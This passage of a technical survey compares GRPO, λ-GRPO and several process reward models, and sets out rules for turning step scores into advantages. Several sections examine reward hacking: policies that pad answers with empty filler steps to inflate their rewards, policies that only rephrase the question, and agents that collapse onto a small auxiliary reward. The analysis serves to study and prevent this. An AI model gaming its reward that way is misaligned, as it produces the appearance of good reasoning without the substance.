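| Rest of rollout 3 | 1 | +1.55 |
| Rest of rollout 4 or 5 | 0 | −1.11 |
| Rest of rollout 1 or 2, and all of rollout 6 | 0.50 | +0.22 |

Rollout 3 has the highest reward in the group, but its opening becomes less likely because rollouts 4 and 5 began the same way and failed. The opening appears three times, so its total contribution is three times −0.22, or −0.66. Sullivan argues that this repetition makes the policy less likely to return to a good rollout. When a common opening has a positive advantage, the repetition strengthens it so much that the policy explores fewer alternatives.

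The proposed correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by the number of rollouts that share the token. (Here λ denotes a set of rollouts and is unrelated to the λ setting in PPO.) Each step in the tree then counts once, so the opening shared by rollouts 3 to 5 contributes −0.22 instead of −0.66. The program only has to find matching prefixes in rollouts it has already generated, which adds negligible computation. However, the contribution is still negative, and Sullivan acknowledges that the correction only lessens the harm to good rollouts.

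The example may not show a flaw. Training aims to raise the average reward, and rollouts with this opening did worse on average than the rest of the group. The successful continuation gets +1.55, so the policy becomes more likely to choose it after this opening. A stronger objection is that three rollouts are too few to judge the opening. If its true success rate were one in three, an estimate from three right-or-wrong answers would have a standard error of 0.27, while the opening's score is only 0.08 below the group mean. λ-GRPO weakens the update but doesn't make this estimate more accurate.

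The repetition is also needed for the sum to estimate the policy gradient, because it weights each opening by how often the policy writes it. Dividing by the count gives a common opening the same weight as a rare one, so the average update generally no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward. Dividing may still be worthwhile in practice, but experiments would have to show that.

The table also shows a limitation that λ-GRPO does not fix. Rollouts 1 and 2 end with the same reward, so their outcomes give no reason to credit either continuation after the rollouts diverge. Both continuations still get +0.22 because GRPO compares every step with the mean of the whole group. A scorer that measured each step's effect would compare the step with the prefix just before it and give both continuations zero.

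### λ-GRPO against plain GRPO

Sullivan compared the two methods on the same Qwen model and on a Llama model with one billion parameters. Each model trained for 1,000 steps with groups of six, once without a KL penalty and once with $\beta=0.04$. These are the average scores, in per cent, on five sets of mathematics and science problems:

| Model | $\beta$ | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
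| Qwen | 0 | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| Qwen | 0.04 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama | 0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama | 0.04 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

λ-GRPO scored higher than GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on individual tests, lower in four and the same in one, but many of the gaps amount to only a few problems. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, the Qwen model trained with the KL penalty scored 40% with λ-GRPO and 30% with GRPO, a difference of three problems. The paper labels its error bars as confidence intervals, but their widths match a single standard error, so 95% intervals would be about twice as wide.

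If we treat the two scores in each comparison as independent, only two of the 20 differences exceed two standard errors. Both come from the Qwen run without a KL penalty, where λ-GRPO led by 8 percentage points on MATH-500 and 9 on OlympiadBench. In that run, plain GRPO had made the model worse than before training. λ-GRPO improved on the original model by less than 3 points on either test, which is within the range of chance.

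λ-GRPO's best accuracy on held-out problems was on average more than 10% higher than GRPO's, and it reached that peak in less than half as many steps. Sullivan tested each model on 125 held-out problems every 25 steps and took the best result, so the peak's height and timing both depend partly on luck. Each comparison also used the same learning rate for both methods, though they may work best at different rates. Sullivan had to choose lower rates for Llama because its training was highly unstable at higher ones.

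The results make λ-GRPO worth trying on larger models and with repeated runs, especially since it adds almost no computation. They provide little evidence about whether GRPO needs a separate PRM, because none of the runs used one.

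## What does a process reward model's score measure, and where do its labels come from?

The step scores in Sullivan's tree estimate the value of a prefix, but only where several rollouts share that prefix. A PRM can score every step of a single rollout. The meaning of its scores depends on its training labels, and researchers have used labels with three different meanings.

### Correctness, value and progress

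In the simplest definition, the score estimates how likely a step is to be correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses this definition but notes that some researchers use the name PRM for a model that estimates the probability of eventually reaching the right answer. That probability is the value of the prefix. A score can also measure progress, which is how much one step changes that value. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) compare the three definitions in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* and choose progress.

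Suppose a policy that solves the counting problem a quarter of the time writes the solution below. The values are invented.

| Line | Correct? | Value after the line | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 50 multiples of 2 up to 100. | yes | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| 100 is a perfect square. | yes | 0.30 | 0 |
| There are 34 multiples of 3. | no | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| But 3 × 34 = 102, so there are only 33. | yes | 0.40 | +0.20 |
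| 16 are multiples of both, so the answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. | yes | 1.00 | +0.60 |

The remark about 100 is true, so it gets a passing correctness score. Its value score is 0.30, the same as before the remark, so its progress is zero. The step that miscounts the multiples of 3 is incorrect, but the prefix still has a value of 0.20 because the policy sometimes corrects such mistakes, as it does here.

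The progress column adds up to 0.75, the final reward of 1 minus the 0.25 the policy started with, so progress divides that gain among the steps. Adding up the values would reward the policy for writing more lines, because even a useless line adds 0.30. Only a correctness score, however, can discourage guessing.

### Human marking

The two founding comparisons of step and outcome labels had people judge the steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. Annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning false information or a move that the solver would have to undo. Every earlier step counted as correct and every later one as incorrect. Under this rule, the last two lines of the solution above would both count as incorrect, although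 one of them repairs the mistake.

After cleaning the data, the researchers had 1,560 marked solutions with 9,856 step labels. They also trained an outcome reward model on 96 solutions to each problem. They then trained policies by expert iteration, in which a policy generates many candidates, a selector picks good ones and the policy learns to imitate them. The outcome model picked from 96 whole solutions, and the PRM picked from 96 candidates for each next step.

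These are the error rates, in per cent, for policies that had first learned from human-written solutions:

| Selector in training | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, choosing from 96 | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the final answer | 35.0 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Outcome reward model | 31.2 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| PRM | 34.4 | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Training on human step labels gave the PRM no advantage over the outcome model. One reason may be that the outcome model had also learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but agreed only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the final answer, and warn that this may not hold for other kinds of problem. The comparison was also uneven, because the PRM had far fewer solutions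 to learn from and its training started from the outcome model's parameters.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) returned to the question at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using GPT-4, the harder MATH problems and many more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly chose wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.

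Annotators labelled steps positive, neutral or negative, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative one. A step was positive if it was correct and advanced the solution, and neutral if it was correct but did not advance it. Annotators therefore judged progress as well as correctness, but Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when scoring solutions, which did slightly better than counting them as negative (78.2% against 77.4%).

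Those percentages come from a test called best-of-N. The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the PRM multiplied its step scores into one score per solution, and the researchers graded the solution with the highest score. The PRM's choice was right for 78.2% of the problems, well above the result for an outcome reward model, which did only slightly better than a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM's choice was right for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

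The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. The large PRM supplied labels in place of the annotators. Step labels gave better results than outcome labels at every training set size tested.

All of these tests used the PRM to choose among finished answers from a fixed generator. They show that step labels can produce a better judge of whole solutions. They don't test credit assignment within a solution, because multiplying the step scores reduces them to a single number. And because the generator was fixed, it couldn't learn to write text that the PRM overrates, as a policy in training can.

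### Labels from continuations

Human marking is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a language model called a completer. The completer continues a solution eight times from each step, and a program checks the answers. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, which is a Monte Carlo estimate of value. Its hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise.

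The *Math-Shepherd* PRM learned from hard labels, which turn an estimate of a step's value into something like a judgement of whether the step is correct. Value and correctness can easily disagree. After the miscount in the five-line solution, the value is 0.20, so a completer as good as the policy would succeed at least once in eight tries with probability $1-0.8^8$, or 83%, and the false line would usually get a label of 1. On 160 GSM8K steps that the researchers marked by hand, hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, probably because each extra continuation is another chance to reach the right answer despite a bad step.

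Using the PRM's scores as rewards in PPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using a learned outcome reward model. The study did not test PPO with a rule that checks the final answer, which is the most important comparison for GRPO.

Sampling eight continuations from every step of a 16-step solution takes 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which needs fewer because it finds the error in a wrong solution by binary search. It first samples eight continuations from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the correct answer, it searches the second half, and otherwise the first half. It keeps halving until one step is left, which takes four rounds and 32 continuations for the same solution.

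OmegaPRM also stores the continuations and searches them for errors in turn. With the same compute, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from the step-by-step method. Luo and colleagues trained on 1.5 million of them. The PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for the one trained on hard labels. *Math-Shepherd* had found little difference between the two label types when the PRM was used to choose among finished answers.

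The binary search finds the point after which the completer stops reaching the correct answer. This may not be the first false statement, because the search passes over an early error if the completer can recover from it. The labels were still useful for choosing answers. With 64 solutions per problem from Gemini Pro, a vote weighted by OmegaPRM's scores solved 69.4% of 500 MATH problems. That was nine more problems than with a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels, which solved 67.6%, while an unweighted vote solved 67.2%.

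### Labels and critiques from other models

Another model can also judge the steps directly, without continuations. Lightman and colleagues did this in their smaller comparison, marking a step wrong whenever the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. *AURORA* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) combines judgements from several prompts. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses neither human step labels nor known answers, and estimates where the first error lies from a language model's next-token probabilities. In each case the new PRM can inherit the judge's mistakes.

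The PRMs described so far output a score as soon as they have read a step. A generative PRM writes a critique before giving its verdict, so it can redo a calculation before judging it. GenPRM, for example, learned from critiques that included checks by code. This format doesn't determine what the score means. GenPRM's labels depend on relative progress, which compares how often continuations succeed before and after a step.

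Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linking Process to Outcome* that generative PRMs are often complicated to train and take a lot of compute to run. If such a model critiques every step separately, it has to write 128 critiques for a group of eight rollouts with 16 steps each, which takes time. The PRM in *Let's Verify Step by Step* scored all the steps of a solution in a single pass.

### Token rewards from outcome labels

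*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls PRMs implicit if they learn without labels on individual steps. The crudest approach labels every step of a right solution correct and every step of a wrong one incorrect. *FreePRM* (2025) does this, but also lets the model express uncertainty to reduce the effect of wrong labels. Like GRPO's advantages, these labels don't distinguish good steps from bad ones within a solution, but a model that sees similar steps in many right and wrong solutions can average out much of the error.

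Yuan and colleagues get token rewards from outcome labels by changing the form of the reward model. They train a language model $\pi_\phi$, keep a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and define the reward of a whole rollout as

$$r_\phi(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a scaling constant, unrelated to the weight of GRPO's KL penalty. With a label $l$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training maximises

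$$l\log\sigma(r_\phi(y))+(1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the reward into a probability between 0 and 1. This makes right rollouts more likely under $\pi_\phi$ than under the reference model, and wrong ones less likely. Like the log-probability of a rollout, this log-ratio is a sum over its tokens:

$$r_\phi(y)=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

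Each term is the reward for one token. With $\beta=0.05$, the value Yuan and colleagues use, a token twice as likely under $\pi_\phi$ as under the reference model gets 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ +0.035. A token equally likely under both models gets zero.

These rewards can be read as a kind of progress. Let $q_t$ be the sum of the terms up to token $t$. Then

$$q_t=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,x,y_{\le t}\big]$$

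The proof uses the fact that $e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}$ is the ratio $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which equals the ratio for the prefix times the ratio for the continuation. Averaging the continuation's ratio over the reference model's continuations $c$ gives $\sum_c\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)\,\pi_\phi(c)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)=\sum_c\pi_\phi(c)=1$. This leaves only the prefix's ratio, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is $q_t$. So $q_t$ is an average of the final reward over possible continuations, weighted towards those with higher reward, and a token's reward is the change in that average.

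The identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it doesn't by itself show that the score predicts success. It concerns the average of the model's own reward $r_\phi$, which matches the real chance of success only if the model scores unseen continuations accurately. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also objects that training fits the total for a complete rollout, but the method then uses partial totals to score prefixes. Many ways of dividing a total among the tokens would fit the outcome labels equally well on a limited set of rollouts.

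In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, implicit PRMs chose among finished solutions better than a reimplementation of Math-Shepherd did, and adding step labels brought no further gain. Zhang and colleagues retrained several kinds of PRM on the same data and got less favourable results for the implicit one. It was slightly behind an ordinary PRM when choosing among 128 finished MATH solutions (53.0% against 54.6%), and far behind when the scores decided which unfinished solutions to continue (47.5% against 58.0%). These two tests used different Qwen models, but a larger gap on unfinished solutions is what we would expect if the objection is right.

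The training method PRIME uses the implicit formula for its token rewards. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME scores each batch of rollouts and updates $\pi_\phi$ on the outcomes of the same batch, so the reward model keeps learning as the policy changes.

### Progress under a separate prover

Exact progress scores from the policy's own continuations would make updates less noisy but leave their average unchanged, as in the earlier example of moves A and B. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore measure progress with a different policy, which they call the prover and write as $\mu$. If $V^\mu_h$ is the probability that the prover reaches a right answer after the first $h$ steps, the progress of step $h$ is

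$$A^\mu_h=V^\mu_h-V^\mu_{h-1}$$

The policy gradient then multiplies the gradient for step $h$ by $V^\pi_h+\alpha A^\mu_h$, where $V^\pi_h$ is the policy's chance of success after the step, $A^\mu_h$ is the prover's advantage for the step, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that advantage. If the prover is the policy itself, the extra term only rescales the average update.

The choice of prover is delicate. A very weak one fails whatever the step, so it measures almost no progress anywhere, and a very strong one succeeds whatever the step, with the same result. Setlur and colleagues suggest a best-of-$K$ prover, which samples $K$ solutions and keeps the best. If it always recognises a right answer, a chance of success of $p$ becomes $1-(1-p)^K$. For moves A and B this gives:

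| Prover | Success after A | Success after B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Best of 4 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Best of 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The best-of-4 prover separates the moves most clearly. But a prover must also favour the right steps, or training would push the policy toward the wrong ones. In a simplified setting, Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much each update improves the policy. The bound rises as the prover's progress scores vary more among the policy's possible steps, and falls when those scores conflict with the policy's own advantages. A prover weaker than the policy can still meet both conditions.

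They tested this by training Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. A learned verifier predicted the prover's progress, which avoided sampling continuations during policy training. Adding progress rewards improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone, and the policies reached a given accuracy in about one-sixth as many training iterations. That comparison excludes the continuations needed to train the verifier. The best prover for both models was the 2-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning, which both policies soon outperformed.

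Policies rewarded for value under strong provers, instead of for progress, learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a restatement, so the restatement gets a high value although it contributes nothing.

### Tying step scores to the outcome

Zhang and colleagues connect the steps to the outcome differently, in a method they call conditional reward modelling. Their model predicts $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability of getting through all $T$ steps and the reward for each step are

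$$S(T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h(t)),\qquad r_t=\log(1-h(t))$$

so the step rewards add up to $\log S(T)$. For the three-line rollout that ended in 83, suppose the model predicts 0.02, 0.03 and 0.96. The rewards are −0.02, −0.03 and −3.22, and the whole rollout has a 3.8% chance of being right. Almost all the blame falls on the last line.

Lightman and colleagues had already multiplied step probabilities to score a solution. Conditional reward modelling trains this product, $S(T)$, to match the outcome. Training raises $S(T)$ for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones. For wrong answers, it also raises the probability the model gives to the labelled position of the first fatal step. The labels came from the Math-Shepherd dataset.

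The model needed those positions, because making the product agree with the outcome does not by itself teach it where a solution went wrong. When a model trained without the position labels chose among 128 solutions to each MATH problem, it was right 38.2% of the time, compared with 44.8% for a majority vote. With a tenth of the labels it reached 47.6%, and with all of them 56.6%.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on these step rewards, without any check of the final answer, averaged 48.5% over six mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 43.7% with a final-answer reward alone, 49.7% with both, and 36.9% with an ordinary PRM alone. The runs used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the small gain from combining the rewards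 could be chance. The method also treats every right answer as free of fatal steps, which is reasonable when a mistake was repaired but misses faulty reasoning when the answer was a lucky guess.

### Where one step ends

Most of these methods start a new step at each line break. Lightman and colleagues first fine-tuned their generator to write one step per line. Luo and colleagues accept any run of tokens as a step and stop their binary search when a piece is shorter than a sixteenth of the average solution. They noticed that many of Math-Shepherd's line-by-line steps made little sense as units, and suspect that a PRM doesn't need solutions to be divided into meaningful steps. Implicit PRMs score individual tokens, so they don't need to divide solutions into steps.

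Long free-form reasoning is harder to divide into steps. A rollout may contain an abandoned approach, a return to an earlier idea and a check of an answer already found. Splitting it at line breaks can produce one step that holds a whole argument and another that holds only the word "Wait". If labelling stops at the first mistake, most of the rollout may go unjudged. DeepSeek-AI gave the difficulty of defining a step in general reasoning as one reason for not using PRMs.

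Long rollouts also take a lot of compute to label. Suppose a rollout has 10,000 tokens in 400 lines. Generating eight continuations from every line, at an average of 5,000 tokens each, would take 16 million tokens. A binary search for the error would need about nine rounds and 360,000 tokens, but it assumes that a solution never recovers from its error, and much of the purpose of long reasoning is to recover from errors. Cutting the rollout into 16 pieces would also use fewer tokens, but each piece would have 625 tokens, enough to contain both a mistake and its correction under a single score.

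## How are step scores turned into advantages?

A PRM gives one score per step, but GRPO needs an advantage for every token. The conversion rule matters because some rules reward a policy for padding its answers even when every step score is correct.

Take the wrong rollout from the counting problem, with a fourth line that states the answer. The scores are again invented:

| Step | Line | PRM score |
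|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 50 multiples of 2 up to 100. | 0.9 |
| 2 | There are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100. | 0.9 |
| 3 | So 50 + 33 = 83 numbers qualify. | 0.2 |
| 4 | The answer is 83. | 0.4 |

### Adding up the scores

The version of GRPO with step scores in *DeepSeekMath* works in two stages. Shao and colleagues first pool the scores of every step of every rollout in the group and normalise them with the pool's mean and standard deviation. Each token then receives the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the rollout:

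$$\tilde s_{i,k}=\frac{s_{i,k}-\text{mean}(\mathbf S)}{\text{std}(\mathbf S)},\qquad A_{i,t}=\sum_{k\ge k(t)}\tilde s_{i,k}$$

Here $s_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in rollout $i$, $\mathbf S$ is the pool of scores and $k(t)$ is the step that contains token $t$. All tokens in a step share one advantage. This rule uses no separate reward for the final answer.

Without the normalisation, adding up the scores from each step to the end gives 2.4, 1.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The sum for step 1 is six times the sum for step 4, largely because more steps follow it. If the policy inserted two filler lines after step 2, such as "Next, we combine these counts", and the PRM gave each of them 0.9 because they contain no error, the sum for step 1 would rise from 2.4 to 4.2, although the reasoning would be no better.

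Normalising the scores changes the incentive but doesn't remove it. If the pool has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the four scores become +1, +1, −1.33 and −0.67, and the advantages are 0, −1, −2 and −0.67. The faulty step gets the largest penalty, but the correct step before it also gets −1. Each filler line would add +1 to the advantage of every earlier step, ignoring its small effect on the pool. Two filler lines would therefore raise steps 1 and 2 to +2 and +1, and training would reinforce these steps even though the padded answer is wrong. If the pool's mean were above 0.9, each filler line would instead lower the sum, and the policy would gain by merging its steps.

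### Clip and Delta

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed two alternatives to raw step scores after a policy trained on those scores filled its answers with empty steps. They used PPO and added the step rewards to a reward for a correct final answer, but GRPO can use both alternatives too.

The Clip rule subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

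$$r_k=\min(s_k-\eta,\,0)$$

With a threshold of 0.8, the four step rewards are 0, 0, −0.6 and −0.4, and the sums from each step onward are −1.0, −1.0, −1.0 and −0.4. A filler line with a score of 0.9 now adds nothing. But no step can earn a positive reward, and a correct step is penalised if the PRM scores it below 0.8. A score of 0.7, for example, gives a reward of −0.1. The policy can avoid such penalties by writing fewer steps.

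The Delta rule subtracts the next step's score from the current one. In a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k=\begin{cases}s_k-s_{k+1}&\text{if }k<K-1\\ s_{K-1}&\text{if }k=K-1\\ 0&\text{if }k=K\end{cases}$$

The last step gets no step reward because the check of the final answer already covers it. In the example, the rewards are 0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0. When they are added up from any step onward, the later scores cancel and only that step's own score remains, so the sums are 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0. Gao and colleagues prove the general result that, under Delta, each step before the last receives its own score times a weight, plus the reward for the final answer.

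Filler therefore no longer raises the credit of earlier steps. The filler line itself still receives 0.9, though, which is more than a difficult correct step with a score of 0.6 would get in the same place. Gao and colleagues also note that the step rewards for a whole solution add up to no more than the first step's score. This limit constrains training less than it appears to, because the update does not maximise that total. Step 3's score is deducted from step 2's reward, but the sum at step 3 starts with step 3's own reward, so it excludes that deduction. Training therefore pushes each step before the last towards a high score.

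Simpler remedies for padding work less well. Averaging the rewards over the steps gives 0.6 in the example, but the two filler lines raise this to 0.7. Gao and colleagues tested several rules on a correct solution padded with nonsense steps, copies of a middle step or copies of the last sentence. Raw scores and a per-step penalty both favoured the versions with nonsense or copied middle steps. With enough copies of the last sentence, the penalty and averaging both favoured the padded version. Clip and Delta kept the returns bounded.

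### Progress

Progress also uses differences, but it subtracts the previous score instead of the next one:

$$r_k=s_k-s_{k-1}$$

The first step's progress depends on a starting value $s_0$ for the problem itself. If $s_0$ is 0.5, the four steps have progress of +0.4, 0, −0.7 and +0.2. A filler line that leaves the score at 0.9 has zero progress. If each token receives only its own step's progress, nearly all the blame falls on the faulty step, and neither correct step is penalised.

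That benefit disappears if the program follows the usual method and gives each step the sum of the progress from that step to the last. The intermediate scores cancel, so step $k$ receives $s_K-s_{k-1}$, the final score minus the score before the step. The sums for the four steps are −0.1, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.2, so the correct step 2 gets the same penalty as the faulty step 3.

Setlur and colleagues avoid this by giving each step only its own progress under the prover, the separate policy whose chance of success defines progress. Their objective is an average over prefixes drawn from the previous version of the policy, so the gradient does not account for how a step affects the progress of later steps. The prover's chance of success on a finished solution is 1 or 0, so its progress over the whole solution adds up to the outcome minus a constant. If progress were summed over steps in the ordinary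 way, the policy would therefore learn only from the outcome.

### The lowest score

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, start from the way PRMs choose among finished solutions. Researchers often rate a solution by its lowest step score, since one bad step can spoil an argument. The method, PURE, uses the same idea in training. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return at step $k$ is

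$$R_k=\begin{cases}\min(s_k,\dots,s_K)&\text{if }k\le w\\ 0&\text{if }k>w\end{cases}$$

For the example this min-form rule gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues keep the usual summation and transform the scores beforehand:

$$s_k^*=\frac{e^{-s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}\,s_k$$

The fraction is a softmax weight that is largest for the lowest score. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so the sums match the formula above. At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, the worst step in the example has a weight of 0.88 and the sums are 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.05. The two filler lines change these sums by about 0.001.

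Here is how each rule treats the original four steps, and what happens to step 1 after the policy inserts the filler:

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 1 with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Sum of normalised scores | 0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −0.67 | +2.0 |
| Clip, threshold 0.8 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
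| Progress, own step only | +0.4 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Progress, summed | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Min-form | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Min-form resists padding, but it does little to separate correct steps from mistakes, which is what made step scores attractive. The two correct lines receive the same return as the mistake, much as they do under an outcome reward, and Cheng and colleagues compare the effect to that of a verifiable reward. Min-form also doesn't penalise a second mistake after the worst step.

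The rule also depends on where zero falls on the score scale. In the table, the faulty step gets a higher return than the harmless line after it. Cheng and colleagues' PRM gives negative scores to wrong steps, so the faulty step gets the lower return. If the scores in the example ran from −1 to 1, they would be 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 and −0.2, and the min-form returns would be −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0.

### Potential-based shaping

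An older theory of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner, explains why differences between scores are safer than the scores themselves. Shaping can easily go wrong. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

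The slides present work by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who found a form of shaping without this flaw. They assign each state a number called its potential, $\Phi$, and make the extra reward the change in potential. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ as

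$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 when later rewards count in full. A learner that returns to its starting point gains nothing from the trip. Ng and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal with these extra rewards is also optimal without them. Other extra rewards carry no such guarantee.

For a language model the states are prefixes, and a frozen PRM's score can serve as the potential. The theorem then has a short proof. Set the potential of every finished rollout to zero. From step $k$ on, the shaping rewards add up to $0-\Phi_{k-1}$, where $\Phi_{k-1}$ is the potential just before the step. If $R$ is the outcome reward, the return at step $k$ is

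$$R-\Phi_{k-1}$$

The potential acts as a baseline that depends only on the prefix, so it leaves the average update unchanged. If it is close to the prefix's true value, it also makes the update less noisy, as PPO's critic does at $\lambda=1$. With raw scores, the return is instead $R+\Phi_k+\dots+\Phi_K$. The later scores depend on what the policy generates next, including how many steps, so they can change which policy is best.

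Setting the final potential to zero is essential because a policy could otherwise raise its summed progress by ending on a line that the PRM overrates. The running example ends with a score of 0.4. Replacing that score with zero changes the last step's reward from 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2 to 0 − 0.2 = −0.2, and the four returns become −0.5, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.2. Each return is the outcome reward of 0 minus the score before the step.

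The guarantee also limits what shaping can achieve: it can speed up learning, but it can't discourage a lucky guess if guessing is the best way to earn the outcome reward. Wiewiora shows that in Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimated return for every action, shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the initial estimates. A poor potential can therefore slow learning. Setlur and colleagues cite the theory of potentials in support of progress rewards, but they don't sum those rewards. Leaving them unsummed lets the prover influence the policy, but it also means that the 1999 guarantee doesn't cover their method.

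### What normalisation does to shaping

The theorem assumes that the learner receives the shaping rewards unmodified. If a program sums each return before subtracting the same constant from every return in the group, shaping still does not change the average update. Dividing every return by the same standard deviation mainly changes the size of the update.

The rule in *DeepSeekMath* normalises each step before the summation, which spoils the cancellation. If the progress rewards in a group have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the normalised rewards of a rollout with $K$ steps add up to

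$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_k-m}{\sigma}=\frac{\Phi_K-\Phi_0-Km}{\sigma}$$

The term $Km$ depends on the number of steps. When most rollouts in a group make negative progress, $m$ is negative. With $m=-0.05$ and $\sigma=0.25$, every line that makes no progress receives +0.2, so padding is rewarded again.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a tiny reward dominate. Wang (2026) studied this in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, using language-model agents in simulated household tasks. At each step the agent predicted what it would observe next and received a reward of 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per episode, whereas completing the task earned 10.

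When every rollout in a group fails, however, the small rewards supply most of the variation. Write $\lambda$ for their weight and $u_i$ for rollout $i$'s total before weighting. If other differences are negligible,

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda u_i-\lambda\bar u}{\lambda\,\text{std}(u)}=\frac{u_i-\bar u}{\text{std}(u)}$$

and the weight cancels. Four failed rollouts with shaping totals of 0.04, 0, 0 and −0.04 have advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. With totals a tenth as large, the advantages would be exactly the same.

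All eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and the usual normalisation collapsed. In the household tasks, the agents learned to predict their surroundings almost perfectly, but their success rate ended at 1% or lower with reward weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate matched that of training without the prediction reward.

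Wang's potential scored the policy's own predictions, so it depended on the policy and Ng and colleagues' theorem did not cover it. The program also normalised individual step rewards, pooling up to 200 of them, instead of whole-rollout totals. A potential that depends only on the prefix and ends at zero would give every rollout in a group the same shaping total, so normalising totals would have no shaping differences to amplify. However, the cancellation of the weight follows from the algebra of normalisation, so it applies to any PRM score that still varies among failed rollouts.

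### A baseline per step or per token

The same difficulty with the number of steps arises when the program subtracts a baseline. Cheng and colleagues considered subtracting the average step reward of the other rollouts, $\bar r_{-i}$, from each remaining step:

$$A_{i,k}=\sum_{j\ge k}\big(s^*_{i,j}-\bar r_{-i}\big)$$

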